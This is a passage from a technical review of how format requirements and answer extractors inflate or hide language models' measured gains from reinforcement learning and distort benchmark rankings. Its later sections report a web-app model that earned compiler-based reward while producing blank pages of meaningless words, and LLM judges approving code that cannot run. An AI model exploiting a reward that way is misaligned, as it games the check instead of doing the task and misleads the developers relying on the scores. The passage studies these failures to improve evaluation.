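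*UltraData-Code* (2026), a collection of code for training language models, deliberately mixes formats by assigning them to examples at random. Half of the examples put the task in a comment above the code, a quarter join the task and the code with no fence, and a quarter use a fence. A model trained on this mixture should be less likely to treat the fence as part of the program.

### Asking finished models for something else

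*LatentMD* (Lee and Kang, 2026) comes closest to testing whether models can drop or change a fence on request. Lee and Kang asked nine models to write Markdown documents containing code examples, with or without instructions about wrapping the whole response in an outer fence. The models added the outer fence 36.9% of the time with no instruction and 19.0% of the time when told not to.

Changing the kind of fence was harder. In Markdown, three bare backticks inside a block that opened with three backticks close it early, so a document containing code needs a longer outer fence or one made of tildes (~). Lee and Kang counted a document as correct only if its fences balanced and its outer fence could not be closed early in this way. When the prompt asked for a backtick fence around the document, 7.2% were correct, compared with 37.0% when it asked for tildes. Telling the models to use at least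 four backticks on the outside cut the average failure rate from 96% to 65%. When the prompt only stated how long the inner fences would be, five of the nine models used three backticks on the outside nearly every time.

Some of this reflects a failure to plan ahead rather than a habit, since a model has to choose the outer fence before it writes the contents. The models are also fairly old, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 among the strongest. The main results do not compare any model with an earlier version of itself, so they show that requests for a different fence often fail, but not that reinforcement learning is the cause.

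*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tests more broadly whether models can depart from trained conventions. Its 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, ask for the opposite of what training usually encourages, such as deliberate typing errors or advice without bullet points. The largest group, 198 questions, asks for code without comments. One example asks for a database command with no comments, no text outside the code block, and variable names made of one letter and a number. A language model grades the responses, and its verdicts matched human-checked scores 98% of the time after tuning.

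Leaving out comments was one of the easier requests. The 22 models scored between 61.8% and 86.2% on the English questions that asked for this, and between 16.0% and 72.7% on requests for unusual formatting outside code. Qwen3-235B without a reasoning phase scored 85.4% on the first group and 21.7% on the second, so a model that usually drops one convention when asked can still fail to drop another.

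*Inverse IFEval* attributes the failures to supervised fine-tuning on tidy, standard responses. This is a reasonable guess, but the benchmark compares finished models, so it doesn't measure the effect of fine-tuning. The paper also reports that models that reason before answering do better overall. For code without comments, this held only in Chinese, where the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 82.9% and the non-reasoning version 70.7%. In English, the reasoning version scored 79.7% and the non-reasoning version 85.4%.

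No published experiment appears to have repeated the crossed design on code. Such an experiment would train a model with a reward that requires a code fence, then compare it with its starting model on requests for a raw file, a tilde fence, no commentary, or one of the edit formats that coding agents use. If code behaves like mathematics, the trained model is most likely to fail on requests for a raw file, since chat models tend to fence code by default, much as Qwen boxed its answers. The grading would have to be stricter than in the mathematics experiment, because a response with both the requested format and the old one would no longer count as a success.

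## How much of a measured gain from training is only format?

A model's score can rise after training because it solves more problems or because the extractor finds more of its solutions. Researchers can separate the two by rescoring stored responses from both the starting model and the trained one with a second, more lenient extractor, which requires no further training or generation. In mathematics and on multiple-choice questions, researchers who did this found that format often accounted for most of the gain. For code there is only indirect evidence, which suggests that the effect is smaller when the starting model already puts its code in fenced blocks.

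### Scoring the same responses twice

Write S for a model's accuracy under a strict extractor and L for its accuracy under a lenient one. The gap, L − S, is the credit the model loses by putting right answers in the wrong place. Because S is L minus the gap, a gain in S always splits as follows:

gain in S = (gap before training − gap after training) + gain in L

The format gain is how much the gap shrinks. The gain in L is the improvement that remains when a right answer counts wherever it appears.

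Chang and colleagues applied this to models trained on GSM8K with a reward for the right number after four hash signs. Their strict extractor read only the number after the hashes, while their lenient extractor took the last number in the response if there was none after the hashes. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 11.1% under the strict extractor and 70.7% under the lenient one. After 100 updates it scored 75.4% under both. Of the 64.3-point rise in the strict score, 59.7 points came from closing the gap between the two extractors and 4.6 from more right answers.

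The table shows the same split for four models, in percentage points (some rows are off by 0.1 because of rounding).

| Model | Strict, before | Strict, after | Strict gain | Format gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1 | 75.4 | 64.3 | 59.7 | 4.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6 | 85.4 | 19.9 | 15.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7 | 91.6 | 13.9 | 14.1 | −0.2 |

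The strict gains differ by a factor of more than four, while the lenient gains all lie between about 0 and 5 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict gain is twice SmolLM2's only because it started with more correct answers in the wrong place. By the same calculation, format accounts for 9.2 points of the 12.5-point strict gain in the small model that Du and colleagues tracked.

The difference in measured gain was even larger on 500 newly generated arithmetic problems. Scored on its most likely response to each problem, Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 1.0% to 98.8% under the strict extractor and from 98.4% to 98.8% under the lenient one. Anyone who saw only the strict scores would conclude that training had taught the model to do arithmetic.

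The size of the format gain also depends on the test prompt. When Chang and colleagues reworded the request for hashes, the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B's score under the strict extractor rose from 11.1% to 54.4%. With the new prompt, the strict gain from training shrank from 64.3 points to 20.1, so a better prompt could have supplied two-thirds of the original gain without training. The lenient gain, which reflects the real improvement, was 3.9 points, close to the 4.6 found with the original prompt.

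The split is only as accurate as the lenient extractor. An extractor that takes the last number will sometimes credit a number that is right by chance, or miss a right answer because the model repeats a quantity from the question after it. If it makes more of these mistakes on the untrained model's looser responses, the gain in L will be wrong too. Math-Verify, which searches the whole response by different rules, gave gains of 3.9 and 4.1 points for the two smallest models, close to the 4.6 and 5.2 in the table. This agreement is reassuring, though both programs could make the same mistakes.

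### Taking the marker out of the reward

The identity is only arithmetic and doesn't show that rewarding the hash marker caused the format gain. Chang and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B again with a reward that still required the right answer but no longer required it to follow the marker. The average strict gain fell from 62.7 points to 7.3 across three runs, and for SmolLM2 it fell from 31.2 points to −0.8 across two runs.

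The marker requirement therefore caused nearly all of the strict gain. Without it, training did not particularly encourage the model to use the hashes, and individual Qwen runs ranged from a loss of 10.4 points to a gain of 21.9. The control is weak evidence of whether the model became better or worse at mathematics, since the strict extractor would miss any improvement that came without hashes.

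Another control changed the marker instead of removing it. One copy of Qwen was trained with hashes and another with a box, and each was tested in its own format. The hash copy rose from 7.1% to 76.1%, and the box copy from 68.8% to 75.8%. Their final scores were within half a point of each other, but the measured gains were 69 points and 7 points. Almost all of that difference comes from the starting scores, because Qwen could already use a box before training. SmolLM2 used neither format reliably at the start, and its gains with the two markers were nearly equal, at about 30 points.

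### What human graders could establish

Even a lenient automatic extractor can pick out an answer that the response did not give as final. Chang and colleagues therefore had two people who took no part in the training read 625 responses from three experiments. The graders first recorded the answer each response gave as final, without seeing the reference answer, and then judged whether it was right. A third person settled disagreements. Some responses remained ambiguous, so the graded gains below are ranges.

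| Experiment | Strict gain | Graded gain | 95% interval, graded gain | 95% interval, strict minus graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 64.3 | 2.1 to 4.8 | −27.2 to 30.4 | 33.9 to 91.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, GSM8K | 31.3 | 2.4 to 9.8 | −20.1 to 24.3 | 7.1 to 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 8.5 | −9.7 to −6.6 | −33.4 to 6.3 | 2.3 to 41.9 |

In all three experiments, the strict gain was larger than the gain in right answers. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the difference was more than half of the strict gain even at the low end of its interval. The grading cannot show whether the models gave more right answers at all, because every interval for the gain in right answers includes zero. The intervals are wide because the graders read at most 30 responses from each group with the same extractor scores, and some groups held hundreds.

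For the two GSM8K models, the gains measured with the lenient extractor fall within the graders' ranges, so the extractor was probably not far off on average. This does not show that it reads individual responses correctly.

### Released models and public extractors

In all of these experiments, researchers trained the models themselves, with a reward designed to study format. Lyu asked how much of the gain is format in models that other groups had trained and released, scored by extractors that other people had written. Lyu compared public base models with versions of them trained on mathematics by RLVR. The tests were multiple-choice questions from outside mathematics: MMLU (school and university subjects), its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge (school science).

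One ARC-Challenge question asks for a runner's average speed. The base model Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained version ended with a boxed B. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks only the trained model's answer correct. Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the trained model led by 30.6 points when scored this way.

Lyu then scored the same responses with a fixed extractor, which accepts a letter in a box or a letter stated in the text, such as after "the answer is". It counts a response from either model as wrong if it finds no stated answer. Under this extractor the lead was 9.8 points, so 20.8 points, or 68% of the original lead, were format gain. This is the subtraction in the identity above, with a public extractor in place of the strict one.

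The main result comes from 46 comparisons, each of one pair of models on one benchmark, with one prompt and one public extractor. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one. The format share of the summed gains is 82%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%.

The cause is that the trained models box their answers more often. Among responses in which the fixed extractor found an answer, 26.6% of the base models' and 58.3% of the trained models' contained a box. The base models put nearly all of their other answers in plain text. In the half of the comparisons where the prompt explicitly asked for a box, the format share was still 79%, against 86% in the other half.

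The pooled comparisons all had a clearly positive gain, and the fixed extractor found an answer in at least half of each model's responses, at similar rates for both models. These criteria raised the share slightly. Pooling every readable comparison with a nonzero gain lowers it to 75%.

The fixed extractor might have produced the result, so Lyu replaced it with language models. Two Claude models read 2,720 of the responses without the answer key or the name of the model that wrote each one, and a third settled their disagreements. By their readings, which no person has checked, the format share was 77%. Where the fixed extractor found a letter, their readings matched it 98.6% of the time. They also found answers in roughly a tenth of the responses where it had found none, and those answers were right more often for the trained models, which explains the slightly lower share.

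### One set of responses, five different gains

Public extractors disagree so much that the choice between them can decide whether training appears to have worked. These are the gains on the same 500 ARC-Challenge questions, from the same stored responses:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH benchmark's code | last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | last box | +30.6 |
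| Qwen2.5-Math | box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | a line reading "Answer: X" | −1.8 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | box or stated answer | +9.8 |

Even the fixed extractor probably overstated the trained model's advantage here. It missed many of the base model's answers because the base model had written out the whole option on its own line. On 80 of these questions, the Claude readers found both models 90% accurate. The real gain may therefore be close to zero, and format may account for more than 68% of the measured gain on this benchmark.

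Across 112 combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest gains that different extractors gave on identical responses differed by a median of 15 points. Part of this difference arises because the simple-evals extractors expect an "Answer:" line, which the simple-evals prompt requests but these prompts never mentioned. Without those extractors, the median is still about 10 points.

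These results don't show how much of any published gain was format. Zeng and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 38.0% to 56.6% on MMLU after training. When Lyu ran the same comparison with a prompt asking for a box, the score changed by +3.8 points under the fixed extractor, +31.8 under the box-only extractor and −12.2 under Qwen2.5-Math's extractor. The published gain of 18.6 points is well inside that range, but it came from a different prompt and sampling method, so finding how much of it was format would require the original responses.

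### Where the format share is small

The evidence for the 82% is too narrow to treat it as a general figure for RLVR. All four pairs behind it come from one group's releases, and three pairs built on two Qwen models account for 98.5% of the total gain. The models all have 7 billion parameters, and the questions are all multiple-choice.

By this test, nearly all of the gain in mathematics, the subject the models had trained on, came from better answers rather than format. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base models and the trained ones boxed 96% to 97% of their readable answers. The average gain was 9.7 points with the box-only extractors and 9.6 with the fixed extractor.

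The share was also much lower for a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained from it with a different recipe, DAPO. It was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu had said before running the test that a share below 40% would restrict the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. The 32B base model already boxed 99.2% of its answers when asked, so training had little formatting left to fix. The low share depends on running Qwen2.5-Math's extractor with the fallback step its developers use. Without that step, the share is 44%. This pair differs from the others in size, recipe and laboratory, so we can't tell from it alone which of these explains the low share.

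A pilot on MMLU with a different prompt gave one of the 7B pairs a format share of 31%, compared with 88% and 86% under the main prompts. Under the pilot's prompt, the base model gave no readable answer in 45% of its responses, and the trained model in 24%. When they did answer, both were right about 56% of the time. Most of the gain that remained with the fixed extractor therefore came from giving a readable answer more often. That is useful, but it isn't better knowledge of the subject, and the format share doesn't count it as format.

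The fixed extractor failed on a Llama 3.1 8B pair because training moved answers out of the places it reads. It measured a 19-point loss, but among the responses it could read, the trained model was slightly more accurate than the base model, at 75.5% against 73.8%.

Across these exceptions, the format gain was large where the starting model often missed the required format and the trained model didn't, and small where the starting model already followed it. With an extractor like Chang and colleagues', whose lenient version never overrides the strict one, the format gain cannot exceed the gap between the lenient and strict scores before training.

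### What is known for code

No published study appears to have measured how much of a coding model's gain in pass rate from reinforcement learning comes from format by re-scoring its stored programs from before and after training with both a strict and a lenient code extractor. The closest results concern how large a gain from format could be.

Format seems to account for very little of the measured gain when ordinary chat models use ordinary code fences. The starting model that Chang and colleagues tested on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ already fenced its code reliably, so there was almost no format gain to make. Training it on mathematics raised its scores on the two benchmarks by only 0.5 and 1.0 points, and pass@64 fell by 1.8 and 1.5. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark that sorts failures by type across several programming languages, found that responses without any code were extremely rare for every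 model it tested, and that most failures came from errors in the programs themselves. However, counting responses without code misses cases where the extractor takes the wrong block, and the paper tested finished models, not the same model before and after training.

Format could account for more of the gain when the starting model is a base model that has never been trained to chat, or when the reward requires something less familiar than a code fence, such as the answer tags that Ghosh and colleagues' models seldom used. Rescoring with a second extractor would also show whether the format reward that raised the HumanEval+ score of Xin and colleagues' mathematics model improved its programming or only its formatting.

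A correct program can also fail every test because its function doesn't have the name the tests call. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 257 MBPP problems with prompts that left out the expected names. The model solved 12.5% of the problems within 128 attempts, compared with 79.4% in a separate run with the names supplied. A model trained on prompts without the names could gain a great deal by learning the benchmark's naming conventions, and scoring with an extractor that is lenient only about fences would count all of that gain as better programming.

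Fetanat also comes closest to checking trained coding models' answers with a second extractor. The study compared the Qwen model with two versions trained by GRPO, one rewarded by tests and the other by a language model acting as judge. When Fetanat generated new answers from the released versions, 63% of the test-trained model's programs and 67% of the judge-trained model's were not valid Python, against 0.4% for the starting model. Trying other extractors on the judge-trained model's answers left the share of valid programs at 33.1%. Of its invalid programs, 98.6% had an unmatched closing bracket, which no extractor can repair.

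Here a second extractor rules out format as the explanation for the difference. But the difference was a loss, and the training may not have caused it. In an earlier run, both trained versions had written invalid code less than 1% of the time, and Fetanat cannot find out what changed because records of the model files and settings are missing.

The identity has been worked through on code only for supervised training, where the format gain was negative. On the repair task that Zhang and colleagues gave their diffusion models, stray fences turned the corrective version's 18-point lead over the original after one round into a 2-point deficit, a format gain of about −20 points. Zhang and colleagues also report that the better repairs did not carry over to writing programs from scratch, where neither fine-tuned version beat the original 8-billion-parameter model.

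### Gains that format cannot easily explain

Some of the gain from reinforcement learning remains after every check on format. For three of the four models in Chang and colleagues' main comparison, the share of right answers under the lenient extractor rose by 4 to 5 points, and each 95% interval excluded zero. The gain also grew with training: in a separate reading of Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses, the lenient gain was 1.7 points after 100 updates and 5.2 after 300. Short experiments may therefore overstate how much of the gain is format, because format improves early and the answers improve slowly.

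For code, results over many attempts are useful evidence. Random format failures lower the score less as the number of attempts grows, and at pass@100 they have almost no effect on any problem the model often solves.

*Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on MBPP and two collections of contest problems, and drew 200 programs for each test problem. With an ordinary reward for correct programs, average pass@1 across problems rose by 9.5 points, pass@10 by 11.5 and pass@100 by 10.6. If the gain had come from fixing sporadic format failures, it should have shrunk with more attempts, but it did not.

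GSM8K shows the opposite pattern. With 256 attempts per problem, the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 99.0% of the problems under the lenient extractor, and the trained one solved 98.6%. Training made right answers more frequent but did not increase the number of problems solved, though the test was so easy that there was almost no room for an increase.

The argument from many attempts is incomplete because some format failures are not random. If the model always picks the wrong function name for a problem, all hundred attempts fail, as in Fetanat's run without names. A further comparison by Le Bronnec and colleagues is harder to attribute to format. Adding a reward for programs that were not near-copies of one another raised the gain in pass@100 from 10.6 points to 17.3. Both kinds of training rewarded correct programs in the same way, so learning to name functions or fence code as required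 should have helped both about equally. The extra 6.7 points probably came from trying different solutions.

Partial test results on longer tasks offer another kind of evidence. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on software tasks that take many shell commands. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 such tasks, the starting model failed in 83 runs. In 84% of those runs it broke none of the tests that had passed before its changes, and the median failed run passed 86% of the new tests. A run would normally pass none of the new tests if the grader had failed to extract its code. The grader had found and run these programs, but they still had a few faults, so the tasks that the model solved only after training mostly needed better code.

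The trained model also took fewer steps, with a median of 98 against 150 on DeepSWE and 78 against 102 on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3. This is weaker evidence of ability, because a model that makes fewer malformed tool calls would also finish in fewer steps.

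## Can a format check hide a real difference in coding ability?

Format affects comparisons between unrelated models in the same way as it affects gains from training. Each model's score is the share of its answers that the grader can extract times its accuracy on those answers, and leaderboards usually report only the product. A strict check can therefore make a strong coding model score the same as a weak one, or lower. Without the check, however, the grader may credit programs that cannot run.

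### Two unequal models, one score

Suppose model A writes a correct program for 60% of problems, but the extractor finds its code only half the time. Model B solves 30% and always puts its code where the extractor looks. Their scores are

- A: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- B: 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.30

A solves twice as many problems as B, and the benchmark shows a tie.

Smaller extraction losses can hide smaller differences in ability. A model that solves 60% of problems scores the same as one that solves 50% if the extractor loses one in six of the stronger model's correct programs and none of the weaker model's. For models that solve 70% and 67%, a loss of about 4% is enough. Formatting errors broke the corrected code about that often in the code-review study that used YAML.

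Sampling several programs per problem breaks the tie only if the extractor's misses vary between attempts. Suppose A always solves the same 60% of problems and the extractor misses half of A's responses at random. With five attempts per problem, A scores 58%, while B stays at 30% if it also solves the same problems each time.

Macedo (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of the Output Format on the Evaluation*, found that 26.4% to 73.7% of code translations needed cleaning up, depending on the model, because the responses mixed code with quotes and ordinary text. Prompt changes and pattern matching together raised the average rate of successful code extraction across eleven models to 92.73%. Without that work, the benchmark would have penalized some models far more than others for how they presented their code.

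### One set of translations, four rankings

*CodeTransBenchmark* shows what this does to a ranking. Eight open models translated programs between languages such as Java, Python and Go, and a translation counted as correct if it ran without errors and produced the expected outputs. The prompt gave an example of the required format and ended with an opening code fence. The researchers then applied four extraction rules:

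- "Strip fences" deletes the fence markers and treats everything else as code.
- "Strip openings" also deletes text that starts with known introductory phrases.
- "Expect a fence" puts the prompt's opening fence back in front of the response and takes the code from fenced blocks in the target language.
- "Score lines" is the benchmark's own method, which sorts code from prose line by line.

The table shows the percentage of correct translations under each rule.

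| Model | Strip fences | Strip openings | Expect a fence | Score lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 23.68 | 53.30 | 53.57 | 56.29 |
| Dolphin-Mixtral | 24.43 | 26.02 | 25.25 | 27.53 |
| Mixtral | 15.61 | 21.52 | 5.40 | 23.14 |
| Dolphin-Mistral | 21.25 | 21.25 | 21.25 | 22.71 |
| Llama 3 | 11.25 | 17.41 | 0.00 | 17.91 |
| Phi-3-mini | 8.86 | 8.86 | 0.00 | 9.75 |
| Mistral | 4.13 | 7.52 | 0.16 | 8.51 |
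| Dolphin-Phi-2 | 1.93 | 2.76 | 2.98 | 3.77 |

The last column is probably closest to the truth, because stray text so rarely passes tests.

Codestral, the only model in the group built for code, solves about twice as many problems as its nearest rival. Under the crudest rule it ranks second, going from 29 points ahead of Dolphin-Mixtral to 0.75 points behind, because more than half of its successful translations came with explanatory text.

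"Expect a fence" distorts the ranking more. Llama 3 and Phi-3-mini tended to open with a remark instead of continuing the code block, and they score zero. Dolphin-Phi-2, the worst model under the other three rules, rises to fifth place, ahead of Llama 3, which solves nearly five times as many problems. This is the clearest case in code of a model ranking above a more capable one because it follows the format.

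The Dolphin models are other models with extra fine-tuning, and the choice of rule matters much less for them. Dolphin-Mixtral leads Mixtral, the model it started from, by 19.9 points under "expect a fence" and by 4.4 under "score lines", so most of that lead comes from format, much as it does for the mathematics models trained by reinforcement learning.

The problem is less uniform across models than the average suggests. "Score lines" beats "strip fences" by an average of 7.31 points across eight models, but Codestral accounts for more than half of the total gain. The other seven models gain 3.7 points on average.

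These are small, fairly old models, compressed to fit on one machine, and each produced only one translation per task. Differences of about a point may be due to chance, but the zeros certainly aren't. Newer chat models put their code in fenced blocks more reliably, so the same rules would probably distort their scores less.

### Rankings outside code

Format checks can also hide differences in ability outside coding. The technical report *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) gives an example from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. When answers were extracted by pattern matching, Gemma-3-27B scored 80% and Qwen-3-32B scored 79%. When human readers scored the answers, Gemma got 80% and Qwen got 85%. The pattern matching extracted Gemma's answers perfectly but missed some of Qwen's, which put the weaker model slightly ahead.

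*The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest on linguistic reasoning, compared each answer with the key by position, so a model could lose a whole row because of one missing line. Light clean-up raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0, and left the scores of well-formatted runs unchanged. The gap between these two models hardly changed, because both had lost about 14 points. But a model with well-formatted answers and a score of 70 would have beaten Claude Opus by nine points before the clean-up and lost to it by five afterward.

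The strict scoring also affected what teams entered in the contest. Thirty-three teams tried having their models reason step by step before answering, but this lowered scores on average, and none of the top six kept it. The reasoning made answers harder to extract and used up time. It could have helped with a more tolerant extractor and a longer time limit.

Large effects of this sort seem rare, though. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. The choice of extractor changed one model's score by 79.7 points, but the median change was 1.3 points. Most comparisons would therefore hold with a different extractor, though a few would be meaningless.

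The way a benchmark counts responses with no readable answer can matter even more. In the audit, it changed scores by up to 99.8 points. For example, suppose a grader could read only two answers in a thousand and both were right. The score would be 100% if the grader ignored the unreadable answers and 0.2% if it counted them as wrong.

When Berriche and colleagues standardized prompts, sampling, extraction and scoring, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Because they changed all four together, these shifts can't all be attributed to extraction. They also found that none of the eight benchmarks was meant to test format compliance, so every point lost to format was a measurement error.

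### When format is half of the reward

Even with perfect extraction, a format bonus can make a large difference look small. Suppose a developer splits the reward equally, so that following the format earns 0.5 and passing the tests earns another 0.5. Two models that always follow the format and solve 20% and 30% of problems have average rewards of

- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60
- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65

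The better model solves 50% more problems, but its average reward is only 8% higher. On a chart of training reward, that 0.05 gap is easy to dismiss as noise.

This is mainly a problem for the person reading the chart, since a bonus that every response earns has no effect on GRPO's updates.

While format compliance is still rising, the average reward can increase even as the model gets worse at solving problems. Suppose the reward gives 0.5 for following the format and, only if the format is followed, another 0.5 for a correct solution. A model early in training solves 30% of problems but follows the format 60% of the time, so its average reward is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.39. Later it follows the format every time but solves only 20%, and its average reward is 0.60. The reward has risen by more than half although the model solves a third fewer problems. On a chart of average reward,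 the format-only run on GSM8K that lost nearly all its accuracy would have looked like a complete success.

*BoT-GRPO* (2026) trained a model to write web apps and, in one version, rewarded only signals from the compiler and ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript for suspicious code. The reward gave no weight to whether the apps worked. About 74% of the apps in the validation set compiled, but they displayed a blank page. In a sample response, the model wrote a container and a heading for a crop-planning app, then filled the body with repeated, meaningless words. The page's elements never closed properly, so the compile check must have been loose.

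These checks do more than look for a code fence, but like a fence check, they can give a working app and a blank page the same reward. Adding a language model that read the source code and rewarded apps for doing the task fixed this.

### An untidy model that coded better

The training study by Ghosh and colleagues offers a more realistic comparison. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen, the 1.5-billion-parameter model, seldom used the required answer tags. It wrote its reasoning between a different pair of tags, apparently a habit from earlier training. The two larger models, DeepSeek-7B and Nemotron-4B, followed the required format more closely.

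The untidy model was the only one that improved on all three code benchmarks. Its single-attempt score (pass@1) on MBPP rose by 4.86%. Scores improved in only 17 of the study's 36 combinations of model, benchmark, group size and measure, and two of the three models accounted for most of those improvements. The table shows pass@1 on the third benchmark, 198 easier problems from the contest site Codeforces, before and after training with groups of four or eight responses.

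| Model | Untrained | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | 4.29 | 5.10 | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.76 | 1.70 | 2.60 |
| Nemotron-4B | 3.33 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

On the introductory APPS problems, the 1.5B model scored 24.14% after training with groups of four. Nemotron-4B fell from 8.79% to 6.28%, and DeepSeek-7B rose only slightly, from 10.23% to 10.58%.

The benchmark scores put the untidy model first because it reliably fenced its code. The training reward could easily have ranked the models the other way round. Only 1.0 of its 3.1 points depended on passing the tests. Suppose both models always earn the 1.5 points for valid, non-trivial code, and that Nemotron-4B always earns the 0.6 for tags and reasoning while the 1.5B model never does. With their APPS scores, the average rewards would be

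- Nemotron-4B: 1.5 + 0.6 + 0.06 = 2.16
- DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B: 1.5 + 0.24 = 1.74

The model that solves nearly four times as many problems gets the lower reward. GRPO never compares responses from different models, so this would not have affected training, but it would mislead a developer who chose between the models by average reward.

Ghosh and colleagues later raised the reward for correctness from 1.0 to 2.0, which increased its share of the maximum reward from 32% to 49%. In the same made-up comparison, the neat model would still lead, by 2.23 to 1.98. The weight on correctness would have to exceed about 3.4 before the more capable model scored higher.

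Their purpose was to stop Nemotron-4B from getting worse, and they changed other settings too. One change restricted training to four layers of the network, and another restricted it to two kinds of weight matrix. These are Nemotron-4B's pass@1 scores:

| Training | MBPP | APPS | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 32.7 | 8.79 | 3.33 |
| Original settings | 32.23 | 6.28 | 2.30 |
| Four layers | 32.86 | 10.13 | 2.83 |
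| Four layers, correctness worth 2.0 | 33.56 | 10.35 | 3.18 |
| Two kinds of matrix, correctness worth 2.0 | 33.92 | 11.83 | 3.03 |

(The untrained MBPP figure follows from the reported 3.7% rise to 33.92.)

Only the step from the third row to the fourth isolates the reward change. It added 0.70 points on MBPP, 0.22 on APPS and 0.35 on Codeforces, which is less than one Codeforces problem. With five attempts per problem, the same change slightly lowered the scores on APPS and Codeforces. Most of the recovery on APPS, 3.85 points, came from training fewer layers. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that too much reward for format caused the decline.

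The contrast between the models also has other explanations. The 1.5B model was better at programming than Nemotron-4B before this training, as its Codeforces score shows, and DeepSeek-7B improved on Codeforces despite its tidy output. The study does establish that a model's use of the required tags was a poor guide to how well it programmed.

### When a missing check hides a loss

A grader can also be too lenient about form. In Fetanat's replay study, two models trained with GRPO suddenly wrote mostly invalid Python. A language-model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read the problem, a reference solution and the model's full response, and judged the response correct or incorrect without running any code. Fetanat then added a check on form alone, requiring the extracted code to parse as Python. The table gives pass@1 on 421 problems from HumanEval and MBPP.

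| Model | Judge alone | Judge and syntax check | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 84.12 | 83.92 | 33.74 |
| Test-trained | 67.45 | 30.05 | 12.39 |
| Judge-trained | 68.10 | 27.59 | 11.42 |

Scored by the judge alone, the judge-trained model was 19% less successful than the starting model. With the syntax check added, the loss was 67%, almost the same as the 66% under the tests. The missing function names in the MBPP prompts lower every score in the last column, so the proportional losses are a fairer comparison than the raw scores.

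The judge approved 60.56% of the judge-trained model's answers that did not parse, compared with 83.35% of those that did. Of its approvals for that model, 59% were for code that could not run. The judge also approved 48% of the starting model's invalid answers, but only 216 of that model's 53,888 answers were invalid, so its score hardly changed.

Extra attempts make this problem worse, although they can help reveal the ability of a model whose code the extractor sometimes misses. A problem counts as solved if the judge mistakenly approves even one attempt, so more attempts give it more chances to make that mistake. With 128 attempts per problem, the judge scored the starting model at 97.15% and the judge-trained model at 96.44%, a difference small enough to be chance. The two models were still 31 points apart on the syntax check and 16 points apart on the tests.

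Fetanat also deliberately added one extra bracket to about 60% of the starting model's answers. This cut the judge's pass@1 from 84.0% to 69.2%, but its pass@32 fell by only 0.24 points. With the syntax check, pass@1 fell from 83.7% to 33.6%. When nearly every answer had an extra bracket, the judge's pass@32 was still 91.92%, although none of the programs could run.

A smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was harder to fool, approving only 30.4% of the judge-trained model's invalid answers and 81.6% of its valid ones. With 128 attempts, it still gave that model a score of 84.8%, compared with 28.3% from the tests. Both judges belong to the same model family, and both damaged models came from one training pipeline, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other judges or faults.

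The syntax check also has limits. Many wrong programs parse, so with 128 attempts the judge and the check together still gave the judge-trained model 66.51%, more than twice its score on the tests. The check also depends on the extractor. After extraction, 33.1% of the judge-trained model's answers parsed, but only 0.04% did with the fences and surrounding text left in. A healthy model's fenced answers would fail in the same way, so a syntax check on the raw responses would again have given the damaged models and the starting model almost the same score, this time near zero.

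## What does it cost to require JSON, an edit block or a tool call?

A format requirement can keep the extractor from finding good programs, and it can also lead the model to write worse ones. No extractor can fix the second problem. To measure it, researchers have to compare responses written with and without the format request, and grade both without penalizing formatting errors.

### Solving and formatting at the same time

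*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared ten models' free-form answers with their answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The tasks were competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing, but not code. Some of the formatted runs also used constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format.

The table shows average accuracy on the three reasoning tasks and how many points it changed when the prompt requested a format and when constrained decoding also enforced it. For Claude and Grok, the last column covers JSON only.

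| Model | Free answer | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
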